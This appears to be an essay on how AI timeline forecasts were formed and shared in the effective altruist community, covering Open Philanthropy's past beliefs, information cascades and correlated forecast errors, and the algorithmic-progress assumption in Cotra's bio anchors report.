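Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy's staff had been earnest but had failed at the very hard task of keeping their timelines from being influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". He would accept only evidence from before ChatGPT's release, because he thought the release had changed which forecasts drew contempt. He also wanted proof that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind them. He did not count internal debate, since an organisation can tolerate dissent without acting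 on it.

A researcher who had worked at CHAI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, commented on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The researcher agreed that if one had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be something like a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of utter ruin. But the researcher doubted that these beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research, reasoning that people almost always want to act on the scenarios where AI comes sooner, which are easier to influence.

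Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will arrive within 15 years, and that a grant would do 20 times as much good if AI arrives by then as it would if AI arrives later. The early scenario contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected value and the later one 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so about 69% of the grant's expected value comes from the early scenario. A funder with a late median estimate for AI's arrival could therefore choose much the same grants as one with an early median estimate.

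Another commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. The commenter cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave AI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036 and said this belief was important to how highly Open Philanthropy ranked the cause. The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022 also recalled spending significant time on what it should do if it had only ten, five or three years. In November 2021, this person had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but by the time of the dispute thought it would more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

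Karnofsky's 2016 post is stronger evidence than the recollections, because he wrote it years before anyone needed to defend Open Philanthropy's record. The recollections come from people with a reason to remember the organisation kindly. Yudkowsky had a reason to remember it less kindly, because his institute had sought its money. He was not persuaded, and argued that a funder which mostly expects AI to come late and do little harm will pay for papers that make things worse. By then the disagreement was more about whether Open Philanthropy's grants had done any good than about what it had believed.

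### What people said in private

Some replies suggested that public forecasts poorly reflected what people believed. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. By the commenter's account, the speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy because they feared others would decide that AI was important to get involved in without also deciding that it was dangerous. The commenter could not name the speakers, so nobody can check this account. If it is accurate, anyone who deferred to the advisers' public positions adopted views that the advisers did not hold.

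A later Open Philanthropy report by Tom Davidson, which suggested shorter timelines than bio anchors, came out two months after ChatGPT. Someone who did much of the engineering for the report said that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. That counts against any suspicion that the funder waited until such views were respectable, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's demand for evidence about who controlled the money.

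The best evidence on the Oxford part of Yudkowsky's charge is a set of forecasts from 2017, which Toby Ord reported in a reply to him on the EA Forum. Staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, drew curves of their probabilities for AGI. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only 17 years ahead at the time, so Yudkowsky's description was wrong at least for this group.

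Ord noted that participants didn't see one another's curves during the exercise. All eight worked at the same institute, though, and could have influenced one another earlier. Five of the eight medians fall between 2032 and 2035. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, recalled 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading researchers argued for five-year timelines and DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had alarmed people. The close agreement among the medians may reflect the same news and conversations.

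### Deference that people underestimate

The former CHAI researcher also said that some communities had certainly deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy on these questions, probably more because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers than because it had money. The researcher thought that the rationalist community around LessWrong deferred heavily to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups tended to underestimate how much they deferred. This is one well-placed person's impression and is not based on any measurement.

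Open Philanthropy seems to have recognised the risk that grantees would fit their views to its own. While at CHAI, the researcher once asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about something, and the person declined to answer for that reason. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that CHAI's staff were too opinionated to adopt a funder's beliefs without question, but later acknowledged that some researchers might have conformed anyway.

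People who defer to Yudkowsky on timelines have a different difficulty, because he avoids giving a date. One commenter estimated Yudkowsky's median as 2028 to 2030, based on a bet he made in 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and a December 2022 tweet about whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. The commenter admitted that both remarks were partly jokes. Yudkowsky replied that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. Survey respondents who named him must have relied on hints like these, or adopted only his general view that AI would come sooner than Cotra expected.

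The former CHAI researcher understood an argument that shaped their timelines but still deferred on part of it. Bio anchors and the work that followed it were among the biggest influences on their timelines, and they defended the approach in detail. It relies partly on an assumption that human-made devices lag behind their natural counterparts by about the same amount in different fields. The support for this was an eight-page document comparing the two. The researcher couldn't have reproduced its choice of measurements, so they felt they were deferring to the people who wrote it on that step.

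## How copying and shared sources produce agreement and error

The former CHAI researcher accepted one step of a long argument from an eight-page document without checking that step. If a hundred other readers did the same, any mistake in the document would shift all their predicted dates in the same direction, and their agreement would make it hard to notice.

People can agree about AI timelines for several reasons. In an information cascade, each person copies the answers they have heard and stops adding their own information, so the group's answer depends heavily on who happened to speak first. People may also all rely on the same report or forecaster without copying each other. Or they may all have seen good evidence for the same answer, like astronomers who agree on the date of the next eclipse.

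An outsider who hears a hundred people give roughly the same year can't tell whether they copied one another, relied on a single source, or examined the evidence themselves. In the first two cases, the outsider will be overconfident if they count the answers as a hundred pieces of evidence. The astronomers' confidence is justified because the evidence would support their date even if only one of them had examined it.

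### A cascade, step by step

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade can form even if everyone reasons well and nobody cares about fitting in. In its model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

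Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each person's private evidence points to the right answer two times in three. Amy speaks first, and her evidence points to yes, so she says yes. Ben speaks next and can work out her evidence from her answer. If his evidence also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he is undecided. Assume that undecided people follow their own evidence. Ben then says no.

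Now suppose Amy and Ben both said yes, and Chloe's evidence points to no. Each piece of evidence for yes doubles the odds, so Amy's and Ben's together make yes four times as likely as no. Chloe's own evidence halves that to two to one in favor of yes, so she says yes too.

Dan knows that Chloe would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he says yes too, and so does everyone after him. The 91st person hears 90 people say yes, but only Amy's and Ben's answers contain any information, so the odds are still four to one. Someone who mistook the answers for 90 independent pieces of evidence would double the odds 90 times and feel certain.

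If Amy and Ben disagree, their answers cancel out and Chloe answers as if she were first. Once one answer leads by two, everyone who follows gives that answer. Each new pair has a 5/9 chance of agreeing, so a cascade starts within the first ten people more than 98% of the time.

Both members of a pair are right with probability (2/3)² = 4/9 and both are wrong with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. The chance that the group locks onto the wrong answer is therefore

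(1/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 1/5.

If the 91 people had pooled their private evidence and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. In a cascade, they do only slightly better than a majority vote of five independent thinkers, which is wrong 21% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that undecided people toss a coin. This makes the group settle on the wrong answer more often, two times in seven, because a cascade can start from one person's evidence and another's coin toss.

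Everyone in the cascade is still behaving sensibly. Chloe would be wrong one time in three if she relied on her own evidence, but only one time in five if she copies. The people after her are worse off, because they never learn what evidence she had.

### When the best-informed person speaks first

A respected expert can start a cascade alone. If the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else in the model follows, because nobody's private evidence is strong enough to outweigh that person's answer.

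A group can do better when its first speaker is slightly less reliable. Suppose Amy speaks first and is right 70% of the time, while everyone else is right two-thirds of the time. They all copy her, so the group is wrong 30% of the time. If Amy were right only 65% of the time, Ben would trust his own evidence over hers when they disagreed, and later people could learn from both answers. Working through the possible sequences shows that the cascade would then be wrong about 24% of the time.

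Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least-informed people to decide first. But they expect the opposite order to arise by itself, since people with weak evidence gain more by waiting to see what others do. They also show that releasing weak public information before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it can make the early choices less informative.

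Cascades are also fragile, because a cascade contains no more evidence after a million people than it did when it began. Agreement produced by social pressure, by contrast, gets harder to break as more people join. In the coin-toss version, a single piece of public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can make people think for themselves again. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated occasional releases of such evidence, with private evidence that was right 75% of the time. The chance that the 1,000th person was in a correct cascade was 81% with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one release per 1,000 people and 98% with an average of ten.

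### How many opinions 91 people are worth

People who share a source can be wrong together even without a cascade. The damage depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict the other's. If it is 1, they always miss in the same direction and, if they are equally accurate, by the same amount.

Take n forecasters who are equally accurate and have no tendency as a group to guess early or late. Each one's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

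σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent forecasters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Clarke's survey had 91 respondents. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, their average would be about as accurate as the average of 9 independent people. If the correlation were 0.3, it would be about as accurate as the average of 3. The last column of this table assumes that each person's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 15 years.

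| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Independent opinions from 91 people | Upper limit with any number of people | Typical error of the average, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | none | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 10.7 |

Asking more people soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.1, adding 900 forecasters to the 91 would raise the effective number of independent forecasters only from 9.1 to 9.9.

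A fairly small shared mistake can produce a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors. Suppose each person's error is the sum of a mistake from a report they have all read and an independent mistake of their own. The correlation is then the shared mistake's variance divided by the total variance. If the shared mistake is typically 5 years and the personal one 15, the correlation is 5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.1. A shared mistake of 10 years would make it about 0.3. Clarke's "ten people" would correspond to a correlation of about 0.09 among 91 respondents.

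No survey has measured this correlation for effective altruists, so nobody knows which row of the table describes them. It would be hard to measure from the spread between forecasts, because a shared mistake moves them all together, and forecasts can also be close together because they are all good. A researcher would have to compare the forecasts with what happened. That could be done now for short-range questions, such as scores on AI tests, if the same people forecast many of them. But the result might not apply to AGI forecasts, because people might share more or fewer assumptions about AGI than about next year's test scores.

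The formula may also overstate the group's accuracy, because it assumes that forecasters share no bias. If everyone in a community tends to guess ten years too early, adding more forecasters from that community will not correct the error.

### Copying in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested whether real people form cascades. Each participant saw a private draw from one of two urns, without knowing which urn was being used. Participants then announced their guesses in turn and earned money if they named the right urn. When early guesses matched, it became rational for later participants to follow them regardless of their own draw, and in most such rounds they did. The sequences were short, so the experiment is better evidence that cascades start than that they last.

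Unlike the urn question, which has only two possible answers, an AI timeline is a numerical estimate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied numerical estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, every individual answer for another two, and nothing about other people's answers for the remaining two.

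Students earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones. They gained nothing by agreeing, and they couldn't argue with or pressure each other.

Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's answers, the spread of estimates shrank sharply, but the group's collective error didn't fall significantly. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range, so a range that contained it typically had to include about one more estimate on each side than in groups that saw nothing. The students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and last rounds, and it rose more when they could see what others had said.

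The result depends partly on the type of average used. The actual number of murders was 198. The students' first estimates had an arithmetic mean of 838, because a few people guessed far too high, and a median of 170. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and came to 174. By that measure, the groups were fairly accurate before the students saw each other's estimates, so they had less room to improve.

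Later research suggests that social influence can help a group whose first estimates are poor. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich. Concentrating influence in a few people tended to improve a group's average when the first estimates included some very high ones, and to harm it when the estimates were more evenly spread. Those very high guesses dominate a simple average, and giving one person extra weight dilutes them. In the paper's theoretical model, this benefit doesn't depend on choosing an expert, because everyone is equally likely to become the influential person.

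AI timelines probably resemble the estimates with very high values, since nobody can expect AGI before today but some people expect it a century from now. Surveys of timelines usually report the median, which already limits the effect of extreme answers without giving anyone extra influence. The benefit that Almaatouq and colleagues found in letting a few people dominate such estimates would therefore be smaller for someone who relies on survey medians than for someone who averages the dates.

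### Four months of exchanging reasons

The students in Zurich saw numbers without any reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was closer to what forum users do, because participants also shared their reasons. According to Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, 169 people spent four months in 2022 forecasting catastrophic risks. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. They worked in teams through four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

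The two groups disagreed on most questions, especially those about AI. Both estimated when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters put the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists at 20.5%, and the experts put it at 45.5%. Fewer than 35 superforecasters and fewer than 25 experts answered each question.

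Forecasters could change their answers until 31 October 2022, the same month Clarke's respondents filled in the form. The organisers then ran a survey without rewards or teamwork, and the gap between superforecasters and experts remained. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the experts gave 16%. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world's output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak.

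Months of argument don't always lead people to agree, and one team's summary suggests why. Some members projected forward from the impressive AI models of the previous year or two, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that hadn't come true. Both sides could accept all of each other's facts and still disagree about which period was the better guide.

The forecasters disagreed, but they were not necessarily independent. Several team summaries cited Cotra, Karnofsky or Metaculus, and one team argued that without strong arguments to the contrary, "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question. One team cited Cotra's move to earlier dates and praised Karnofsky's numbers for drawing on several approaches. Those approaches included Cotra's bio anchors, so the two sources overlapped.

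Even people who reject a source's conclusion can share some of its errors. Hadshar and the institute put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model but kept her estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need. The resulting chance that enough computation would be available by 2050 was about 20%, compared with about 46% in Cotra's 2020 report. If Cotra's estimates of the computation needed were wrong, both results would be wrong in the same direction.

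### How well the cascade model fits AI timelines

Chloe's information was lost because Dan couldn't see her evidence. But forum users often publish their reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see all the earlier evidence, where a cascade can't make a mistake permanent. Even if Chloe says yes, everyone can still see her evidence for no, and enough such evidence eventually changes people's answers.

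A date also reveals more about a person's evidence than a yes or no does. If Chloe hears 2035 from two people and her own evidence points to a later year, she can say 2038. Someone who knows how she weighed the evidence can then work out what her own evidence was. In a footnote, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, the group generally converges on the right one.

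The model also has people speak only once, in a fixed order, and doesn't require new evidence to ever appear. Forum users can change their minds, and new AI systems come out every few months. The model implies that these differences should break many mistaken cascades.

For these reasons, the strict model describes published timelines poorly. It fits better when people see only what others decided. A student may see several friends leave other fields to work on AI risk but never hear why. Changing careers is closer to a yes-or-no choice than naming a year, and it is easier to see than the reasoning behind it. People may also round their dates or talk only of "short" and "long" timelines, and then a small piece of contrary evidence may not change what they say.

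The correlation formula doesn't depend on who spoke first, whether people gave dates or yes-or-no answers, or whether they published their reasons. A clear, public and persuasive report can produce correlated errors if most readers accept a wrong assumption in it. Publishing the reasons gives critics a chance to find the mistake, but the errors stay correlated until people take the criticism into account.

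### What one person gains and the group loses

None of this means an individual should refuse to defer. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that individual students' estimates in the Zurich experiment had improved after they saw other people's. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) accepted this in *Reply to Farrell* but argued that the group could still suffer.

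Both can be right because the average of individuals' squared errors equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the individual estimates. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and two friends had predicted 2030 and 2060. Their average was 2045, 5 years too late. Their squared errors were 100 and 400, an average of 250. If they had talked and moved to 2040 and 2050, their squared errors would have been 0 and 100, an average of 50. Each friend would have been closer to the truth, but their average would still have been 2045.

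The friends would have good reason to feel more confident in their own dates. An observer might also feel more confident in 2045, but without good reason, because the two dates were now only ten years apart. Rauhut and colleagues worried about such observers, for example an official who asks a panel of experts for advice and assumes that the truth lies within their range.

The conflict is sharper when everyone defers to the same person. Suppose each of 91 members has a typical error of 15 years and the best forecaster has a typical error of 10 years. Any member who copies the forecaster becomes more accurate. If they all do, the group's average also has a typical error of 10 years. The average of their own dates would have been more accurate than the best forecaster, with a typical error of 1.6 years if their errors were independent, 5 years if their errors had a correlation of 0.1, and 8.3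 years if the correlation were 0.3.

Above a correlation of about 0.44, the members' own views would have so much in common that averaging them would gain little. The forecaster would then do better than the group, which would lose no accuracy by copying. Whether effective altruists lose much by deferring to someone like Cotra depends on how different their own views would otherwise be. A member who has never studied AI may have little to contribute, while one who designs computer chips may know something that the forecaster doesn't.

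No single member has much reason to worry about the loss. If one person out of 91 copies the forecaster, that person's date improves and the group still has 90 other opinions. The harm comes when most people make the same sensible choice. They may also be unable to reverse it. In the replies to Clarke's announcement, one commenter described people who throw out their own model of AI progress and adopt a better forecaster's number as having "destructively deferred". Their date may be more accurate for now, but they no longer have a model for revising it when something unexpected happens.

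A group can keep some of the benefits of both independent judgment and deference by collecting everyone's own estimate before anyone sees the others, then letting people defer. Lorenz and colleagues saw the value of this but thought it would be hard to do in an open society, where people keep learning from polls and the media what others believe. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2017 exercise used this method, though it couldn't remove any errors the staff already shared.

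## What the most trusted reports rested on

Comparing the reports behind forecasters' dates might reveal a shared mistake that comparing the dates won't, because a careful report lists its inputs. Bio anchors is the obvious report to start with. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote it, shared the top spot on Clarke's list, and several others on the list had used her work.

### From the brain to a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI ("TAI"). During training, a system learns from data, and the cost depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, the computers must perform. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

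Cotra began with the number of FLOP that a transformative AI would take using the algorithms of 2020. She put the human brain at very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and allowed an AI ten times that, given how sophisticated neural networks looked at the time. A network running at that speed would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more data, and Cotra used a rule drawn from experiments to estimate how much. The computation needed for training is then

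F × H × (K × P^α).

F is the number of FLOP the AI performs per second of its own working time. H is the horizon length, the stretch of work after which the training process can measure how well the system did. The part in brackets is the number of such stretches a network with P parameters must train on, where K and α come from the experimental rule.

The horizon might be a single word, or at most the length of a call, for a customer-service chatbot, and years for planning a company's strategy. If the horizon is one second and the network needs 10¹⁵ of these stretches, the total is 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ FLOP. With a horizon of 10⁷ seconds, about four months, it is 10³⁸. The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the horizon.

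In her report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra weighed six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She gave most of the weight to three based on neural networks with short, medium and long horizons. The other three were based on the computation used by evolution, the size of the human genome, and what a person learns in one lifetime. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

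The remaining inputs were the growth in what companies would spend on a training run, the falling price of computation, and algorithmic progress, which lets researchers get the same result with less computation. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes a diagram by Kokotajlo that combines these inputs. A rising line shows the largest affordable training run, which grows as spending rises and the price of computation falls. Each falling line starts from a different possible requirement for the computation needed to train transformative AI, and shows that requirement shrinking with algorithmic progress. Transformative AI becomes affordable, for a given requirement, where the rising line crosses that requirement's falling line.

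According to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 and thought anything from 2040 to 2090 was defensible. She called the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's view, and asked people not to spread it in simplified form, for instance by posting its main charts on Twitter.

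### The people who used it

The report grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, though Cotra warned readers not to treat it as either man's view. Karnofsky summarised it for general readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it the forecast he found most informative. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also drew on a survey of AI researchers and on other Open Philanthropy reports, but said his best guesses were similar to those of bio anchors. Any mistake in Cotra's inputs could therefore have affected his dates, even if the other sources reduced the effect.

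In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that the method had most of the weaknesses people had pointed out to him. He valued it for setting limits on AI timelines rather than for picking a year.

Davidson kept the structure of bio anchors and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up the rest. His report, published by Open Philanthropy, defines the effective compute of the largest training run as software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. The growth rates of these factors add together, so an error about software affects the forecast date as much as an equal error about spending. Davidson was forecasting AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which differs slightly from what Cotra forecast.

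Davidson thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky for feedback in the acknowledgements of his *Takeoff speeds report*. These are the five people Clarke's respondents named most. A respondent who named three of them as separate sources was therefore naming people who had all commented on the same model. Commenting on a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it, and Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach.

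Kokotajlo wrote most of the section of Davidson's summary that explains the framework. His disagreement with Cotra was about how much computation AGI needs. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a LessWrong post, he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates. That supports Clarke's decision to give him his own category, since the anchors were the most subjective input. But unless he also replaced the growth rates, he would still have shared any error in them.

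Epoch also had links to both reports. Its staff programmed the interactive version of Davidson's model, and it published a visual guide to bio anchors with detailed feedback from Cotra. Nevertheless, in its 2023 review, Epoch gave Cotra and Karnofsky together only 29% of the weight among judgement-based forecasts, compared with 63% for Samotsvety and Metaculus.

If a shared input made Cotra's and Karnofsky's dates ten years too late but didn't affect the others, an average using Epoch's weights would be about three years too late, while the estimate of a reader who relied only on Cotra and Karnofsky would be off by the full ten. Epoch's weights reduce the error only if the Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters hadn't picked it up from bio anchors, and the weights don't indicate whether they had.

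### One paper about image classifiers

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with figures that Epoch had collected since 2020. Alexander applied most of Crox's corrections to Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He wrote that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, and so had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres, but had ignored that companies were also running each training job for longer.

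They badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a tripling. Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise describes models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year because of new training techniques and better data. After ten years, a given amount of computation goes about 14 times as far at the lower rate and 59,000 times as far at the higher one.

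Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

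She then assumed a slower rate. Image classification has a simple score that many researchers can work directly to improve. Nobody could yet do that for a transformative AI, so she expected progress towards one to come indirectly, and perhaps to require separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments were reasonable, and she added that other readers might prefer to assume a faster rate.

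She also wrote, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the other three. She knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace in 2013, but chose not to examine it closely and relied on Christiano's summary. Christiano thought the study suggested halving times of between 13 and 36 months. Many people deferred to her report, but she had partly deferred to Christiano on the input that turned out to matter most.

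Alexander attributes the error to the fact that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and frontier tasks, where many gains remain. Forecasting transformative AI required the rate of progress on frontier tasks.

### What the error cost in years

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, covering that distance takes

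12 / log₁₀(g) years.

He says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold annual growth and that the true figure was 10.7-fold. The formula gives about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher.

In the same post, Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch's measured growth in physical computation, excluding gains from algorithms (3.6 times 3.0 is about 10.7, allowing for rounding). He may have carried over the wrong number, or the two figures may happen to match. Crox's own figure for Davidson's original model was about 2.5-fold, compared with about 12-fold in the updated one. The table therefore includes both versions of the assumed rate, along with two in which only algorithmic progress changes.

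| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover a factor of 10¹² | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold: Crox's figure for Davidson's original model | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold: Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson assumed | 22 | 2042 |
| 4.7-fold: as 3.6, but with Hernandez and Brown's rate unadjusted | 18 | 2038 |
| 8.3-fold: as 3.6, but with Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress | 13 | 2033 |
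| 10.7-fold: Epoch's figures throughout | 12 | 2032 |

The 2.5-fold row gives 2050, the same as Cotra's median, which makes me more suspicious of the 3.6 figure. But her report averaged over a wide range of requirements, so the match could be a coincidence.

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes between eight and nine years of the ten-year gap when starting from 3.6, and about 14 years of the 18- or 19-year gap when starting from 2.5. Both are roughly four-fifths of the gap or a little more, so Alexander's diagnosis holds despite the doubt about his figure.

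The 4.7-fold row shows how much of the difference came from Cotra's judgement and how much from her source. Using the paper's rate unchanged would have brought the date forward by less than four years, and switching from that to Epoch's rate brings it forward by about five more. Anyone else who relied on the same paper would have had the same five-year gap, however carefully they reasoned about everything else.

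Alexander is less convincing when he plays down the horizon length. He argues that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the answer. That is true of the average, but the neural network estimates alone span seven orders of magnitude, which take nearly 13 years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth. If the true value had been at one end of that range, the horizon could have mattered about as much as the growth rate did.

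The former CHAI researcher who replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because of a different omission, the acceleration that AI would cause before it became transformative. Davidson's feedback loop added that acceleration, which by Alexander's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander objected that the loop can't explain why progress had already been faster than forecast, because AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by early 2026. The researcher could still be right about the effect of this acceleration in later years.

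Crox's result also depends on an assumption about AI's abilities in late 2024, not only on Epoch's growth rates. Alexander reports that putting Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, but in Crox's own calculation they moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation required by a factor of about 5,000. He called this the more debatable of his two changes.

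Both men took their growth rates from Epoch, so their judgment that Cotra's rate was too slow depends on another shared source. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than physical computation, and some critics think Epoch overstates it by confusing more efficient ways to run existing models with better ways to train new ones. Crox's conservative scenario assumes algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year. Combined with Epoch's figure for physical computation, that gives total growth of 5.4-fold a year and a timeline of about 16 years, which would put the date around 2036. In that scenario, Cotra's rate would still have been too slow, but by much less.

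### What the critics saw

Soon after Karnofsky began promoting bio anchors, Yudkowsky attacked it in a long essay. He doubted that the amount of computation the brain does is a useful guide to how much an AI needs. He also thought new ideas arrive in leaps, which a model with a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. He read Cotra's model as implying that researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power. He found this absurd, because in 2006 nobody knew how to train a network with many layers.

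In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that the argument didn't depend on modern deep learning and allowed for changes of paradigm. In a more specific reply, quoted in Alexander's 2022 review, Christiano looked at the chess program that won a world computer championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, its makers could have won using about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have given them a well over 1,000-fold advantage, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But software looked far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old algorithms couldn't reach it at any practical scale.

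Christiano was discussing chess, but his point is close to Alexander's later explanation of the AlexNet error. Progress looks slow when researchers measure it by how much less compute they need to repeat an old result. Christiano was one of the people closest to bio anchors and had made this point publicly, but apparently no one applied it to Cotra's estimate.

Yudkowsky also argued that new ideas were more likely to bring AI early than late, and Alexander credits him with being right about the direction. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI before the 2050s either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better. The first now looks right. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this gives Yudkowsky too little credit. It counts test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while working on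 an answer, as just the kind of change he had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it changes the long-run trend very little.

The same post explains that errors partly cancel when an estimate multiplies several guesses. If there are five guesses and each is typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of between four and five. That only works if every guess has some connection to the truth. Averaging across several anchors does not help if the way of choosing them is unsound. The post gives the example of the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation comes from nematode worms.

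An early critic who writes as nostalgebraist came closest to finding the error. His main complaint, which Alexander considers mistaken, was that Cotra's forecast simply assumed Moore's law would continue. But he also pointed out, almost in passing, that she had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers and had admitted to spending little time on it. He said she had "spent time on the wrong things".

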